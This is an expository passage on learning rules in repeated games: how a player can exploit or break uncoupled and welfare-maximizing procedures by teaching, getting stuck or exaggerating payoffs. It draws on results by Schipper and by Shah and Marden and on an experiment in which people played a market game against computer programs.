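| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If player 2 always defects, player 1 can do no better than defect too.

By Proposition 3, some rule is safe in such games, but the two-period procedure is not. The following calculation is not in Schipper's paper. Suppose that player 2 follows the two-period procedure and player 1 always defects, except that after both players have defected twice in a row, player 1 cooperates once. This changes the profile, so player 2 goes back to drawing at random and cooperates half the time.

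In the long run, player 1 defects against a random opponent in six periods out of seven, earning 0.5 on average, and earns nothing in the seventh. Player 1's overall average is 3/7, or about 0.43, which is more than its equilibrium payoff and its leader payoff, both 0.2. Player 2 happens to average 0.2, the same as at the equilibrium.

Player 1 gains here by keeping player 2 from settling, unlike the teacher in the market example, who gains by letting Colin settle in the wrong place. Player 1 can do this because the procedure searches among all actions, including ones a player has no reason to choose.

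Common-interest games are the other exception. Under Schipper's modified rule, both players end up with their highest possible payoff, so neither can gain by teaching.

Neither exception extends far. Suppose that every game in a class has a pure equilibrium, and that the class contains all common-interest games and every game that combines one player's payoffs from one game in the class with the other player's from another. Schipper's Proposition 4 shows that no uncoupled rule that finds equilibria throughout such a class is safe from deviation.

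The variation on the running example in which the column player gets 60 at BA is one such combined game. Its only equilibrium, AA, pays each player 40, but a column player who keeps playing B can lead a learning opponent to BB and get 50. A similar restriction applies to games solved by dominance. If other games with positive total weight are added, along with the combinations they create, some player again has a reason to deviate.

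### People playing against learning computers

The theory shows that a player can gain by teaching, but real players might not discover how. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Rage Against the Machines* (2008; journal version 2010). More than 600 people, most of them on the internet, played a 40-round market game against computers. They knew that their opponent was a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which one.

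In each round, the participant and the computer chose quantities q₁ and q₂. The price was 109 − q₁ − q₂, or zero if this was negative, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Schipper's example is a scaled-down version of this market with most of the quantities removed:

| | Participant's quantity | Computer's quantity | Participant's profit | Computer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
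| **Participant leads** | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| **Both try to lead** | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

One program chose a best reply to the participant's previous quantity, with a little random noise. This rule is uncoupled, and without the noise it reaches the equilibrium if both players use it. Against this program, internet participants produced 52 units on average and the computer produced 28, close to the quantities for a leader and a follower. Laboratory participants, who were paid according to their profits, also produced more than the equilibrium quantity against this program, with 49 units to the computer's 29.

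Dürsch and colleagues classified participants as leaders if they produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the best-reply program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players were leaders. On average, first-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit and repeat players earned more.

One participant found something better than leading. They repeated a cycle of four quantities, with small variations:

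| Participant's quantity | Computer's best reply to the previous quantity | Participant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The participant flooded the market in one round, which drove the computer out in the next, and then made large profits while the computer returned. Ignoring noise, the average profit is 1,520, which is more than a leader's 1,458 and 2 less than the best possible whole-number cycle. The leader payoff in Proposition 2 is therefore only a lower bound on what a teacher can earn. The participant described this approach as "tried to trick him" and, later, "tricked him".

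Participants could exploit every program except one that copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round. That program is not uncoupled, because it uses the other player's profit. It also drove quantities up and left both sides with low profits.

People may teach one another less than they teach computers. Average quantities against the computers were more than 33% above the equilibrium quantity overall, and more than 17% above it in the laboratory, but they were about 9% below it in a similar earlier experiment with human opponents. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about fairness towards one another or expect a human opponent to retaliate.

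None of the programs used the two-period procedure, and participants could hardly have steered its choices in 40 rounds. If a participant had produced 54 units in every round, a computer drawing from 110 quantities would have needed 12,210 rounds on average to choose the best reply, 27, twice in a row. Learning this slowly makes a program harder to exploit in a short game, but the participant would not have benefited from an equilibrium either.

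### A stuck or random player under the two-period procedure

A player might depart from the procedure without any plan, for example because a machine is faulty. In the running example, the effect depends on what the faulty player does. These figures assume that the column player follows the procedure:

| What the row player does | Where play goes | Average payoff to each player in the long run |
|---|---|---|
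| Follows the procedure | AA or BB, after 10 periods on average | 45 |
| Always plays A | AA, after 6 periods on average | 40 |
| Always plays B | BB, after 6 periods on average | 50 |
| Draws at random in every period | never settles | 32.5 |

If a player is stuck on one action, the others in effect play a smaller game in which that action is fixed. Hart and Mas-Colell's convergence proof applies unchanged to this game, so the others settle on one of its pure equilibria if it has one. The search is usually shorter because there are fewer action profiles.

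However, the stuck player may not be playing a best reply. In the hunt that needs all three hunters to choose stag, if one is stuck on hare, the others settle on hare too. If one is stuck on stag, the others are equally likely to settle on stag or on hare, and if they settle on hare, the stuck hunter gets nothing.

The smaller game may also have no pure equilibrium, even if the full game has one. In Jaggard and colleagues' three-player example, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies whenever player 3 chooses their second action. If player 3 is stuck on that action, the other two keep searching forever.

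A random player does more damage because no profile can last. Each time the random player changes action, the others see a new profile and draw again too. In the running example, all four profiles occur equally often in the long run. The column player averages 32.5 under the procedure but would get 35 by always playing A.

### Welfare-maximizing rules with one deviant

The two-period procedure is designed only to reach an equilibrium, so a player who deviates can do less damage to it than to a rule designed to maximize total payoff. Shah and Marden study this damage using Marden, Young and Pao's rule, which is completely uncoupled and maximizes welfare when experiments are rare.

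If one player chooses at random in every period, the others' payoffs keep changing for no reason they can see. In the limit of rare experiments, the others are all discontent and choose at random too, so every profile occurs equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the average total payoff falls from 1 under mutual cooperation to 0.75.

A stuck player can also lower the total payoff, even when stuck on the right action. Suppose that player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates. Player 2 then gets 0.5 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting. The rule makes players more likely to settle when their payoff is higher, so player 2 defects most of the time, and the total falls from 1 to 0.8.

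In that example, defecting is at least the best outcome for the player who still follows the rule. Shah and Marden's three-player game removes even this consolation. With player 3 stuck on B, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

The top right cell has the highest total in the game, 1, so player 3 is stuck playing the action that the best profile requires. If everyone followed the rule, the players would spend most of their time in that cell.

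But player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 cannot make player 1 discontent without player 3's help, so player 1 settles on B. Player 2 then does the same, and the total falls to 0.2. The welfare guarantee requires interdependence, which the game has when all three players can move but loses once player 3 is stuck.

Shah and Marden's Theorem 3 extends the problem to every completely uncoupled rule. If the payoffs in the top right cell are changed to 0, 0 and 0.1, the best profile with player 3 stuck on B has player 1 playing B instead of A. But player 1's payoffs are the same as before, and player 1 sees nothing else. Player 2's choices cannot pass on any information because they do not affect player 1's payoff. Player 1 must therefore behave the same way in both games, so no completely uncoupled rule can select the best profile in both.

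If one player in the prisoner's dilemma chooses at random and cooperates only half the time, no rule for the other player can keep both cooperating.

### Gaining by exaggerating one's payoffs

A player can often gain by changing the procedure slightly. Under Marden, Young and Pao's rule, a searching player accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is small. Shah and Marden add a parameter b between 0 and 1, so that the probability becomes ε^(b(1−u)). A player with a higher b is less likely to accept low payoffs.

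If one player uses b₁ and all the others use b, the players select the profile with the highest total payoff, counting the deviant's payoff b₁/b times. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma player 1 uses 1 and player 2 uses 1/2, so player 1's payoffs count double. Mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the profile in which only player 1 defects scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The players select the second profile, and player 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.5.

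This adjustment does not work if the others already use b = 1, the highest value allowed. But player 1 can then switch to a different rule that more readily gives up low payoffs and accepts high ones. Shah and Marden show that, with suitable settings, the others' learning leads to a profile that gives player 1 their highest payoff in the game.

Their Theorem 6 shows that no completely uncoupled rule that always leads to welfare-maximizing profiles can avoid this kind of problem. The proof has player 1 follow the rule faithfully, but replace each payoff received with a different number before using it:

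| Profile | Player 1's real payoff | Number player 1 uses instead | Player 2's payoff | Total that the rule maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The players behave as they would if the numbers in the third column were player 1's real payoffs. The rule maximizes the total payoff in every interdependent game, so it must do so in the game with these payoffs, where the total is highest when player 1 defects alone. Player 1's real payoff there is 0.8, compared with 0.5 from following the rule honestly.

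Player 2 could exaggerate in the same way. If both do, the two profiles in which exactly one player defects tie for the highest total, at 0.9. If the rule treats the players alike, each averages 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 they would get if both were honest. But exaggerating is better for each player whatever the other does, so in this example the choice of whether to follow the rule honestly is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Exaggerating gives 0.8 instead of 0.5 against an honest player, and 0.4 instead of 0 against one who exaggerates.

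The relabelling would have no effect on the two-period procedure, because it keeps player 1's payoffs in the same order and so changes no best reply. To manipulate that procedure, a player has to act against their own best replies, as Rowena does when she produces a lot. Pradelski and Young's rule is more open to manipulation because it adds up payoffs across players. In the earlier example, tripling the row player's payoffs moves the selection from AA to BB, so the row player would gain 10 by pretending that their payoffs were three times as large.

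### When a designer installs the rule

Pradelski and Young, like Marden and colleagues, intend their rules for engineered systems. A designer who controls a whole wind farm chooses the learning rule for every turbine, so no turbine will switch to another rule. This is a good answer to Schipper's results and to Theorem 6, provided that one designer controls all the parts. If several companies own the turbines and each earns money from its own output, the companies again have an incentive to exaggerate.

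It does not resolve the problem raised by Theorem 3, because a turbine can get stuck or behave erratically even when nobody gains from it. In Shah and Marden's examples, one such turbine is enough to break the welfare guarantee, but the examples do not show how often this would happen in real wind farms or how much power would be lost.

The two-period procedure handles a stuck component better, since the others still find an equilibrium among themselves whenever one exists. But it handles occasional errors very badly. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has one equilibrium, which takes them about a million periods to find on average. Suppose also that one player chooses the wrong action once in a million periods. Each error changes the profile, so all ten players start drawing again and need about another million periods to return. They would therefore spend only about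 half their time at the equilibrium.

Under Pradelski and Young's rule, a single error at an equilibrium usually causes only a brief interruption, because the other players wait to see whether the change in their payoffs lasts.

Shah and Marden suggest that players may need to communicate or coordinate to withstand a deviant, since players who see only their own payoffs cannot detect one. The two-period procedure requires players to see everyone's actions, which gives them more evidence of deviation. In a long search, a two-action component would keep the same action through twenty joint draws by chance only about once in 500,000 tries. The procedure does not use such evidence because its memory covers only two periods.
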